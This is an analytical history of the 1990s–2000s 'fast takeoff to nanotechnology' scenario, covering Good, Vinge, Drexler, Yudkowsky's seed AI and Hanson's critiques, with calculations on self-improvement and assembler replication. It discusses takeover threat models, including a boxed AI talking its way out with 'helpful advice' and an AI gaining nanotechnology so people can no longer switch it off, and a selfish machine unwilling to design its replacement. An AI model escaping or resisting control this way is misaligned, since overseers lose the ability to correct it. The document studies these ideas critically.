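# Fast takeoff to nanotechnology: the early-2000s argument about losing control of a self-improving AI

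## The ideas behind the argument, 1965 to 2000

Fast takeoff to nanotechnology is an artificial intelligence (AI) scenario that a small group of writers developed in the 1990s and early 2000s. In the scenario, an AI of roughly human ability begins to improve its own design. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and within weeks or hours it becomes a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. It then works out how to build molecular nanotechnology, machines that make objects by placing molecules in chosen positions. With these machines it can act on the physical world faster than any government or company can respond, and people can no longer correct it.

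"Takeoff" is AI's passage from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it. A fast takeoff, called "hard" at the time, is too quick for people to respond to, while a slow or "soft" takeoff lasts months, years or decades. The supposed driver of a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. The scenario combined two lines of speculation with largely separate origins, one about machines that design better machines and the other about manufacturing at the molecular scale.

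### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good was a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a research lecture for IBM, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people put a good enough machine to work designing a better one. He thought this could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he thought, was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

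Three years later, Good (1962) sketched a route in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He supposed that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a further small percentage would then produce a baby Newton or better. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance far faster than ever before, with giant strides every month in fields such as medicine. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so Good proposed letting it improve itself, for instance by growing larger. He wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He guessed the date would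 be 1978. He thought machine intelligence might have a ceiling, perhaps because a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise, but he considered this unlikely.

Later writers who quote Good mostly use a passage from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument that others have used since.

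The inference leaves out how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to design, and the speed of improvement depends on both. If every generation took twice as long as the last to make the same gain, machines would keep improving forever without anything like an explosion. Good came closest to giving a number when he claimed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, twice the money would probably buy ultraintelligence. The documentary maker James Barrat reproduces this claim in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

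Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that quotations often drop this condition. Good assumed that people would have to learn from the machine how to control it, so they would have no other source of instructions if it was not docile. Even so, the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, which his former assistant gave to Barrat, he suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in that sentence, because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

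### Vinge and the division into hard and soft takeoff

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, first wrote about what he called the Singularity in a magazine column of January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He set out the idea in full ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He used the word for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and existing models of the future stop working. He saw four ways to get there: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

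Unlike Good, who had argued from the design of machines, Vinge argued from the speed of thought. Animals seldom adapt faster than natural selection can work, but people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would break with the human past as sharply as humans broke with the animals. The change might come "in the blink of an eye", but he admitted that he had only analogies to offer about what the world would look like a month or two afterwards, or a day or two. The analogy with human evolution supports the idea that a new way of solving problems can change the pace of progress, but it gives no reason to expect days instead of decades.

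Vinge was more pessimistic about control than Good had been in 1965. He disagreed with Eric Drexler, the engineer behind molecular nanotechnology, who also expected superhuman machines but believed that people could restrain them with rules or physical confinement and examine their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. He thought rules built into the machine's mind would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competition would favour versions without them. He also thought that, because of competition, no law could stop the development of such machines.

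The imagined prisoner has only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed. Strong superhumanity would also differ in quality. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years. He also described how superhuman intelligence might never arrive. Engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex design work, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. The world would have very powerful computers, but none would ever become aware.

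The terms hard and soft takeoff appear in a message Vinge wrote in September 1998 for an e-mail debate about his ideas. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, divided possible futures into three classes: no Singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. He gave no duration for either kind of takeoff. He associated AI with a "high possibility" of a hard takeoff, and expected a very gentle takeoff from the "Metaman" scenario, in which humanity and its machines gradually grow into a single global organism.

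He then ranked the outcomes as if he were betting, an exercise he called foolish. He put a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first. His second choice was nearly the opposite, no Singularity at all, because people would never get beyond the software engineering of the day and would fail to manage complexity. The amplification of human intelligence and Metaman tied for the next place. The hard takeoff he described would come from large numbers of small connected processes, so a person can believe in a hard takeoff without believing that it will come from a single AI in a single laboratory.

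The economist Robin Hanson, who had organised the debate, was dissatisfied with this answer. In the selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he concluded that Vinge's Singularity seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson wrote that Vinge's views on how soon and how fast were separate opinions, which Vinge would not elaborate or defend. The complaint was fair, because Vinge had just reduced his position to two claims, neither of them about speed. He claimed that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years if technical progress continued, and that progress afterwards would be harder to understand.

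### Drexler's assembler

Accounts of the other line of thought usually start with the physicist Richard Feynman, who asked in 1959 what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. The Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, credits Drexler with elaborating the idea. In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed designing protein molecules as a first step towards molecular machinery that could position reactive groups with atomic precision. Drexler (1986) presented the proposal to general readers in *Engines of Creation*.

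In ordinary chemistry, the molecules in a flask collide at random, and the chemist steers the result by choosing ingredients and conditions. In positional assembly, a machine would hold a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and press it into place so that the bond forms there and then. Drexler called such a machine an assembler. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle liken it to an industrial robot and to the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by following a sequence of instructions. An assembler would follow instructions too, but it would also control the position and orientation of every part in three dimensions.

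Freitas and Merkle also reproduce, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a description of the device as a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A reader behind the box runs through a tape, and signals from the tape move the arm and change the molecular tool at its tip. Conveyors bring molecules for fuel and building material. The speed estimate is based on enzymes. A fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second without a conveyor, so a powered arm should also work quickly.

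An assembler is itself an arrangement of atoms, so one with the right tape and materials could build another. The proposal depends on this self-copying because one arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to assemble a gram of carbon. Anything of visible size therefore requires enormous numbers of arms, and copying is the easy way to make them. One design in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* has a copying cycle of less than fifteen minutes. In the full sense of the word, an assembler is a molecular machine that can build a wide range of structures, including copies of itself.

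*Engines of Creation* is a popular book, and Drexler referred readers who wanted the physics to *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical analysis of molecular machinery, manufacturing and computation. Such an analysis can show that a design breaks no physical law, but not how long engineers would need to build it, and nobody had built an assembler by 2000. Hanson remarked in the 1998 debate that Drexler had privately expressed dramatic opinions about how soon nanotechnology would come and how fast the world would then change, but had not, to Hanson's knowledge, defended them in public. Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley later argued over whether the chemistry would work at all.

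The meaning of "nanotechnology" also changed. In the 1990s it could still mean Drexler's proposal. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* uses it interchangeably with "molecular manufacturing" and compares placing atoms to building with Lego blocks. By 2000, when the United States government announced its National Nanotechnology Initiative, scientists and funding agencies used the word for almost any material or device with features smaller than about 100 nanometres, such as fine powders, coatings and carbon nanotubes. Most of these products are made in bulk, and none needs a machine that places molecules one at a time, so success in making them is weak evidence about assemblers. Drexler's proposal is now called "molecular nanotechnology" or "atomically precise manufacturing".

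### The people and where they wrote

The speculation about AI and the speculation about assemblers met in a handful of organisations and mailing lists:

- 1986: Drexler published *Engines of Creation* and co-founded the Foresight Institute. He still chaired it in September 2001, when he wrote *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001) for *Scientific American*.
- The 1990s: the Extropians mailing list brought together people who hoped that technology would greatly extend human life and ability.
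- 1996: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was still in his teens, began to publish essays on the Singularity on his own web pages.
- September 1998: Hanson's debate about Vinge's ideas ran for two weeks on the Extropians list.
- July 2000: Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, later gave its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky also ran SL4, a smaller and more technical mailing list on the same subjects.

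Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at the start of his career, also took part. The 1998 posts already mention his "singleton thesis". A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Hanson became the most persistent critic of the fast scenario within the group.

The argument took place within a small circle. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. He invited Good, Drexler, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, along with well-known outsiders such as the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Good's 1965 paper had appeared in an academic annual and Vinge's essay in a NASA conference volume, but most of the group's writing about takeoff appeared on web pages and mailing lists, without peer review. Any criticism came from other list members. Hanson complained that many people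 foresaw large and fast change but didn't agree on what it was or why they expected it, so no one view got enough scrutiny.

The lack of outside review mattered most where AI and nanotechnology met. In a message of 18 September 1998, which Finney and colleagues include, Yudkowsky put the Singularity between one hour and one year after the creation of an AI with superhuman scientific ability. He said he had only an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and accepted the existence of fast physical tools on Drexler's assurance. If Drexler worried about programming such fast computers, Yudkowsky would assure him that this seemed the more probable of the two achievements. He added that he knew of nobody who understood all the fields well enough to project the whole course of events, though his forecast depended on all of them.

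### The argument in five steps

The complete argument has five steps. Each can fail even if the ones before it are true.

1. An AI can improve itself. Once its ability is comparable to that of its designers, it can find changes to its own design that make it more able.
2. The improvement compounds and is fast. Each gain makes further gains easier to find, by enough that the AI passes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours.
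3. It happens in one place. A single AI, or a single project, gets so far ahead that nobody else can catch up or hold it in check.
4. It yields powerful physical technology. The AI turns its thinking into a means of acting on the physical world on a large scale, and molecular nanotechnology is the standard example.
5. People can then no longer correct the AI. They cannot switch it off, change its aims or undo what it does.

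## The case that a self-improving AI would take off in weeks or hours

Yudkowsky supplied most of the early argument for the first two steps, that an AI can improve itself and that it improves quickly. Good and Vinge had left the speed of improvement largely unexplained. Between 1996 and 2002, Yudkowsky explained it in two very different ways. The better known explanation is a short calculation about computer chips, which he did not believe himself. He made his serious case in essays about an AI that rewrites its own program.

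### The recursive Moore's law

In the 1990s people used "Moore's law" loosely to mean that computers double in speed at regular intervals. Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave the interval as eighteen months and said it had been two years until about fifteen years earlier. In "Staring into the Singularity", a web page from November 1996, Yudkowsky predicted what would happen to the interval once computers did the research. He announced the page to the Extropians list in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), calling it an attempt to "forcibly drive home" how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be.

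Suppose that AIs as able as human engineers take over chip design. They need two years for the first doubling, just as people do. After that they run twice as fast, so two years' worth of their work takes one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months and the one after it three months, which gives a total of

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

By this reasoning, computing speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. If the AIs could use each small gain at once, without waiting for a full doubling, that would happen after about 2.9 years.

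With whole doublings, the full run always takes twice as long as the first doubling. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) gave a version in which the first doubling takes eighteen months and the run ends after three years, and he put a date on it. He estimated that the human brain performs 10^17 operations a second and that the computers of the day performed 10^12. Closing that gap takes nearly seventeen doublings, or about twenty-five years, and the final three years bring the date to roughly 2025. Other versions gave different dates: the text that Hanson quoted in 1998 had computers reaching human level around 2035, while the version that Papworth (2005) copied in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* arrives at 2021. At an eighteen-month doubling time, a tenfold change in the estimate for the brain shifts the date by about five years but does not change the length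 of the final run.

The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but research often gets harder as the easy ideas run out. If each doubling takes 50% more work than the one before, the run lasts eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much, the harder work exactly cancels the faster thinking, and speeds go on doubling every two years as before. If the work grows faster than that, each doubling takes longer than the last.

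Even if each doubling of speed takes the same amount of work, the calculation gives a slow takeoff with an abrupt finish, not one that lasts weeks or hours. After three and a half years the machines think only eight times as fast as at the start. They reach a thousand times their original speed about a day and a half before the end. People would therefore have years to notice and respond.

Yudkowsky called the argument "totally implausible" ten days after announcing the essay. In the message where he dated the Singularity to 2025, he wrote that the argument was too optimistic, because a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world after four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think.

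### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Two years later Hanson examined the calculation on the Extropians list. He considered it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Finney and colleagues include his message and the replies. Hanson could not tell whose computing power was supposed to determine the pace, so he tested two interpretations.

On the first reading, the pace of hardware progress depends on all the thinking that humanity does, with or without machines. Hanson answered that for most of history the population grew greatly while computer hardware did not improve at all, and that the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in doubling times. On the second reading, only the thinking that goes into hardware research counts. Hanson believed that doubling times had not shortened in proportion to the number of hardware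 researchers over the past half century, though he had no figures and asked whether anyone else did. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers the next year would halve the doubling time, or that a large number of them could have advanced computing much in 1700.

Hanson's evidence is about the number of researchers, while the calculation is about their speed, which can have a different effect. One engineer who thinks a hundred times faster avoids the duplicated effort and waiting that slow down a hundred engineers working in parallel. Hanson's objection still weakens the calculation. Bostrom's figures show the doubling time shortening by only a quarter, and if it took ever more engineers to achieve that, each doubling must have needed more work than the last.

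Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, pointed out that the feedback loop already existed. Engineers use one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted that anyone could build current chips without their predecessors. The minds behind Moore's law were therefore not the "constant, unenhanced minds" of Yudkowsky's essay. Sullivan expected computers to take over more of the work, but asked why the result should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". The loop had run for decades and produced steady doublings. Yudkowsky later guessed, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, that much faster computers would help Intel's engineers cut an eighteen-month doubling time only to about seventeen months.

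Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, and that it was not plausible as a scenario. He said nothing justified assuming that the doubling time would stay the same forever, or that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He thought the scenario erred on the slow side, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He still held that once technology can enhance intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, and that this positive feedback "vastly speeds things up". This does not answer Sullivan, because money in a savings account also grows by positive feedback without ever exploding.

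The same reply contains the estimate of "between one hour and one year", which excludes the time the AI would take to go from human ability to superhuman science. Yudkowsky gave no calculation for either end of the range. He thought he could build the AI within five years if he had a Manhattan Project behind him and computing power equal to one human brain. With much less computing power, it might take ten.

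Hanson did not regard any of this as a technical analysis. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, answered that he could make up a graph of power, intelligence and speed from past trends, but that it would be "a statistical lie". He preferred to state rough models without "impressive mathematical uniforms". He referred Hanson to two longer documents for the reasoning behind them: "Coding a Transhuman AI", which he described as about half finished (Yudkowsky, 1998, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*), and a summary called *Singularity Analysis*.

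### The loop inside a seed AI

The serious argument for such a fast takeoff is about software. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It keeps redesigning itself until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can create nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, described this process with three quantities. Power is the computing hardware available to the AI. Efficiency is how much intelligence its program gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence depends on both power and efficiency. A more intelligent AI can write better code for itself, which raises its efficiency and makes it more intelligent still.

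Whether self-improvement dies out depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. Suppose one round of redesign raises the AI's intelligence by one unit. If that unit allows a further gain of half a unit, then a quarter, and so on, the gains add up to two units and the AI stops improving. Yudkowsky called this a bottleneck. If each gain allows another at least as large, the gains continue without outside help, as in a nuclear chain reaction. He called the level at which this begins the "Transcend Point". At a later "Singularity Point", the AI also improves its own hardware.

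Computing power stays roughly fixed in the first phase, since better chips need a factory and take months to arrive. A rewritten program can run as soon as it compiles, so the seed AI argument fits a takeoff of hours far better than the recursive Moore's law does. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* recently examined the same possibility, that progress in algorithms could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

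Yudkowsky expected the AI to get stuck before it took off, rather than accelerate smoothly. It would probably get stuck when it could speed up parts of its program but could not understand the program's overall architecture. Once it understood the architecture, it could write new abilities for itself, and then it would "go all the way". He estimated that this "sharp snap upwards" would begin below human level, pass it rapidly and stop only when the AI was intelligent enough to build fast physical tools.

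Yudkowsky's best reason for expecting a sudden jump is spare computing power. Human programmers do not know how the brain works, so their first seed AI may be very wasteful, needing perhaps a hundred times the computing power of a brain to run a crude and barely conscious mind. If this AI then learns to use its hardware as efficiently as a brain does, its old level of intelligence will need only one per cent of the machine. It can use the rest for further improvement without buying or building anything. The argument is sound if the first design is that wasteful, but that is a guess. Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers' design might instead be more efficient than the brain. The AI might then have no spare capacity and could stay at human level through two or three more doublings of computer power. He set ten years as the upper limit for such a delay, without saying why.

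*Singularity Analysis* is largely a reply to the philosopher Max More, who was sure human-level AI would come but did not see why superintelligence should immediately follow. Yudkowsky thought this the best objection in the debate and admitted more than once that More could be right. He even strengthened it by pointing out that all humans operate at much the same level of intelligence, which could mean that any mind tends to get stuck at that level.

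Yudkowsky had two answers. The first was that people do not wire their own brains. Genes direct a much simpler process that does the wiring, so humans have never been in a loop where greater intelligence produces a better brain, and the human level is poor evidence of where such a loop would stop. The second was that an AI with every human ability would also have a computer's abilities, so its total ability would be well above human. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten him. When this Kasparov wondered how to get his queen to a certain square, a million moves would pass through his mind in a fraction of a second. An AI with the same kind of advantage in programming would improve itself better than its builders could.

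### Why an AI might improve faster than a brain

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, attributed a quick rise past human level to self-improvement, the ability to add computing power, the speed of transistors compared with neurons, and unnamed "other reasons". A companion text from the same year, "General Intelligence and Seed AI", contained the theory behind the list. The more academic *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described the human mind as many interdependent subsystems running on "massively parallel 200Hz biological neurons".

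A one-gigahertz processor takes five million steps in the time a 200-hertz neuron takes one. A mind that ran faster than ours by that factor would get through a year of thinking in about six seconds. But the ratio is a limit on what might be possible, not a prediction of how fast the first AI will think. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by having about a hundred billion of them, with a hundred trillion connections. A computer with just enough total power to match the brain would think at human speed, however fast its clock. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in *Singularity Analysis*, where he wrote that a clumsy early version might take up a tenth of the Internet and "still run at glacial speeds". In 2002 he made the narrower claim that an AI could trade its parallel power on complex problems for greater speed on simple ones, which people cannot do. Later advocates dropped the link between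 chip speed and thinking speed, and Muehlhauser (2012) explicitly declined to assume that faster computers mean faster thought, or that Moore's law would continue.

Access to source code was more important to the argument, because it separates an AI from every earlier mind. Humans cannot reprogram their own neurons. Evolution can change the design of the brain, but it makes one small change at a time and keeps only those that help immediately. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky illustrated this limitation with the genetic code. DNA has 64 three-letter "words" but uses them for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so it could encode many more amino acids. Evolution cannot add them, because giving one word a new meaning would wreck proteins all over the body unless millions of other changes happened at the same moment. Human engineers routinely make coordinated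 changes of this sort, and an AI that understood its own design could make them to itself.

Yudkowsky added that programmers are handicapped because the brain has no region dedicated to computer code. It does have a large region for vision, which lets people rotate an object in their minds without knowing any geometry. He proposed giving an AI a comparable "codic cortex" so that it could perceive code directly and watch large stretches of it run.

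More hardware would also help, since an AI could spread over whatever computers it had access to, while a brain is limited by the size of the skull and the food the body can eat. Once one AI had learned a skill, it could be copied onto more hardware, while people have to train each new expert from childhood.

All these advantages make it likely that a capable AI could improve itself faster than people can improve themselves. But in 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that relying on an AI's intelligence to help build the AI has a "chicken-and-egg limit", because a weak AI cannot understand a system as complicated as its own program. At first it could tune only small parts of itself, with the programmers telling it what counted as better. Real recursive self-improvement would come only after the AI had significant general intelligence, so someone would first have to solve most of the problem of building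 a mind.

### Eurisko, the example of the time

Yudkowsky's standard example of a program that changed its own way of thinking was Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It grew out of Lenat's earlier program AM, which explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some were for finding promising topics and experiments, and others were for judging whether the results were interesting. AM did well for a time, then stopped producing interesting results. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed this to AM's inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

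Lenat's remedy was to have the program explore heuristics themselves. Eurisko could test its own rules, alter them and use the altered rules to find further ones. Its most famous success came in 1981 in a tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of warships. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, the program won easily and became the top-ranked player in the United States, with a fleet built on principles it had discovered "with some help" from Lenat. The amount of help matters because a program that needs a person to choose among its ideas is not improving itself.

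Eurisko did not take off. Yudkowsky argued in *Singularity Analysis* that this was because it could not program new domains. It could improve rules within a subject Lenat had set up, but could not build the machinery for thinking about a new one. Lenat and Brown's account fits this. AM had stored mathematical ideas as short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language so close to mathematics that small, almost blind changes to the code often produced another meaningful idea. Other subjects had no such ready-made language. Eurisko could rewrite its heuristics, but Lenat had to do the most important redesign, engineering a suitable language, before the program could make progress.

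Ken Haase, who worked on similar programs at MIT, wrote that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) reviews both programs.

 

Yudkowsky conceded in 2002 that Eurisko's results were controversial and that Lenat may have mildly exaggerated them. He still thought them unprecedented, and found it odd that later researchers had made little use of the idea of self-modifying heuristics. He also saw the stall as a precedent for his prediction that an AI would get stuck before it could understand architecture. Eurisko is evidence for that bottleneck, but not for the claim that an AI improves rapidly once past it, because Eurisko never got that far.

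### The assumptions of 2001

The phrase "weeks or hours" comes from a table in section 2.2 of *Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky published in June 2001. By "Friendly AI" he means an AI whose actions benefit people and keep benefiting them as it changes itself. The table contrasts what a cautious forecaster would assume about AI with what a cautious designer of Friendly AI should assume.

| Cautious assumption in forecasting | Cautious assumption in designing Friendly AI |
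|---|---|
| Self-improvement is slow and needs human help or practice in the real world. | The AI redesigns its own mind rapidly, without human input or real-world experience during the change. |
| Self-improvement takes off only near human-level intelligence. | Systems without general intelligence can start an open-ended build-up. |
| Slow takeoff, with months or years to pass human level. | Hard takeoff, with weeks or hours to superintelligence. |
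| Friendliness has to survive minor changes in the AI's mind. | Friendliness has to survive drastic changes. |
| The AI has to cooperate with people and work within the world economy. | The AI has its own powerful nanotechnology and far more power than anyone else. |
| Someone can pull the plug if the first version goes wrong. | The first version must get past human level without a single unrecoverable error. |

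Yudkowsky used a toll bridge to explain the difference. An owner who wants a safe revenue estimate assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across, but an engineer who wants a safe structure assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. The engineer can plan for those trucks without predicting them, and an AI designer can plan for a hard takeoff while thinking it unlikely, because a design that survives a hard takeoff will probably survive a slow one.

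Yudkowsky also argued that an AI that controls traffic puts a few million lives at risk, while an AI with advanced nanotechnology puts billions at risk. By simple arithmetic, a 0.1 per cent chance of the second deserves as much weight as the certainty of the first. He said he did not strictly follow such arithmetic, but he thought it showed that designers should consider the stakes as well as the odds. He recognised that caution has a limit, however, because sufficiently harsh assumptions make any engineering problem impossible.

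None of this is evidence that a hard takeoff will happen. A second table in the same section shows this, because some of its cautious assumptions are the opposite of what Yudkowsky expected. Under them, designers should prepare for many different AIs, though his default scenario had only one, and for irregular, error-prone hardware, though he thought AI would at first run on ordinary hardware.

Yudkowsky made the forecast separately, in section 2.3. He wrote that he pictured an "ultrarapid takeoff" partly because it was the cautious assumption and had the highest stakes, but also because he thought it "actually the most likely scenario". He gave no probability. For support, he cited the dynamics of recursive self-improvement and referred readers to "General Intelligence and Seed AI". A reader can accept the bridge analogy and still reject this forecast, and showing that a hard takeoff is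 improbable does not show that designers can ignore it.

### What Yudkowsky argued and what he assumed

*Singularity Analysis* is subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses", and some of the guesses are much better supported than others. Yudkowsky gave substantial reasons to think that minds better than human ones are possible: evolution produces clumsy designs, neurons are slow, and a mind that can read its own program has options no human has had. He also gave a good reason why improvement need not naturally stop at the human level.

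An AI that reached human level would not necessarily be able to improve itself far beyond it. The computer scientist J. S. Hall points out that if people can eventually build an AI equal to themselves, that AI could presumably build another equal to itself, but it does not logically follow that either could improve without limit. Unlimited improvement requires each gain to lead to another at least as large. Yudkowsky stated this condition clearly in 1998 but offered no measurement or estimate to show that an AI would meet it. He attached "no great force" to his claim that architecture was the last bottleneck, and called it just a guess.

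He also left out how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose an AI needs ten rounds to get from human ability to superintelligence. If it can redesign and test itself in an hour, the takeoff lasts ten hours. If each round needs a month of experiments, the same gain takes ten months. Fast hardware is a reason to expect short rounds, but the AI must still test whether each change has made it more intelligent, and some tests may take a long time however fast its processors are.

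In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) told Hanson that the debate came down either to the dynamics of a specific AI, which people could argue about, or to "battling analogies", which they could not resolve. In 2001 nobody had a specific AI of the right kind to examine. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it expected from investment in intelligence, so that past evidence could count against one curve or another.

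## The step from fast thinking to nanotechnology

An AI that became superintelligent within hours would still have to act through existing tools, which in 2001 mostly meant people. It could send e-mail, place orders and give advice, but somebody would have to carry out nearly every physical step at human speed. For a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, ten minutes of manual work would last the equivalent of nineteen years, and a next-day delivery would take about 2,700.

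These waits limit how much fast thinking can speed up a project. If thinking takes nine tenths of the time and physical work the rest, even an infinitely fast mind would still need a tenth of the original time. In a 1998 comment on Vinge's ideas, Max More wrote that a superfast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and that physical change would take time unless full nanotechnology and robotics already existed. Yudkowsky expected the AI to get around this limit by developing the fast tools itself.

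In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) used the term "rapid infrastructure" for any means of acting on the physical world on a large scale in a short time. He assumed that an AI would seek it, and named molecular nanotechnology as a technology that would qualify. One reason was that its basic operations are fast. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, Drexler had calculated that an assembler's arm would be fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could therefore swing back and forth fifty million times as often. The other reason was that atoms are precise parts that nobody has to manufacture. To copy itself, a robot factory would need motors, bearings and chips from other factories, while an assembler would need only simple chemicals and energy.

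### From more computers to power over the world

In September 1998 Yudkowsky gave Hanson his hypothesis, which Hanson quoted in his reply. Yudkowsky expected intelligence beyond the human level to follow "a very fast trajectory" from about five times human intelligence to nanotechnology and billions of times human intelligence. At this stage nanotechnology mattered mainly as a way to make computers. Once an AI had improved its program as far as its hardware allowed, it would need more hardware. Yudkowsky therefore wrote that arguments for a Singularity usually need to assume at least one technology that could manufacture "massive computer power in a short time".

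Hanson replied that he did not know what a multiple of human intelligence meant, since computers already beat people at arithmetic by far larger factors. He suggested measuring intelligence by the income a thinker could earn from solving real problems, and he asked for more precise definitions of "rapidly" and "short time". Yudkowsky answered that he had defined these terms elsewhere in the debate. But Hanson's question about the multiple was a good one, because in the argument the AI becomes able to invent nanotechnology at five times human intelligence. Without a way to measure intelligence, nobody can say why the threshold should be five rather than two or five hundred.

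By 2001 nanotechnology had a larger role. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described his default scenario, in which a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and then develops extremely advanced technology, including nanotechnology, "in the minimum-time material trajectory". The phrase presumably means the quickest path that physical law allows from the equipment people have now to the most advanced equipment possible. The AI would then have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He wanted a Friendly AI to use this power to develop nanotechnology safely and help humanity through the change.

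Yudkowsky considered this potential power an unavoidable, direct consequence of how fast an AI could improve itself. That conclusion also requires some reason to think that the quickest path to nanotechnology is short. A more intelligent AI can find the path sooner, but it cannot make it shorter than physics and the available equipment allow. If the quickest path includes ten years of construction, even the best planner will need at least ten years.

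### How copying multiplies machines

Part of the reason was Drexler's estimate of how fast a machine could copy itself. In *Engines of Creation* he estimated that the arms, tape reader, chemical processors and simple computer needed for a self-copying machine would total fewer than 150 million atoms. He then assumed a billion, to leave a wide margin for error. Working at a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under seventeen minutes.

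If only the original machine made copies, it would make 36 in ten hours. But each copy also starts copying, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours it has doubled 36 times:

2^36 = 68,719,476,736, or more than 68 billion machines.

They would be hard to see. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, so all 68 billion machines together weigh little more than a milligram. Another thirty doublings multiply this by a billion. The total passes a ton after about eighteen hours, which agrees with Drexler's "less than a day". The result depends heavily on the copying time:

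| Time to make one copy | Time to 68 billion machines (about a milligram) | Time to about a ton |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 1 hour | 1.8 hours |
| 1,000 seconds | 10 hours | 18 hours |
| 1 day | 36 days | 66 days |
| 1 month | 3 years | 5.5 years |

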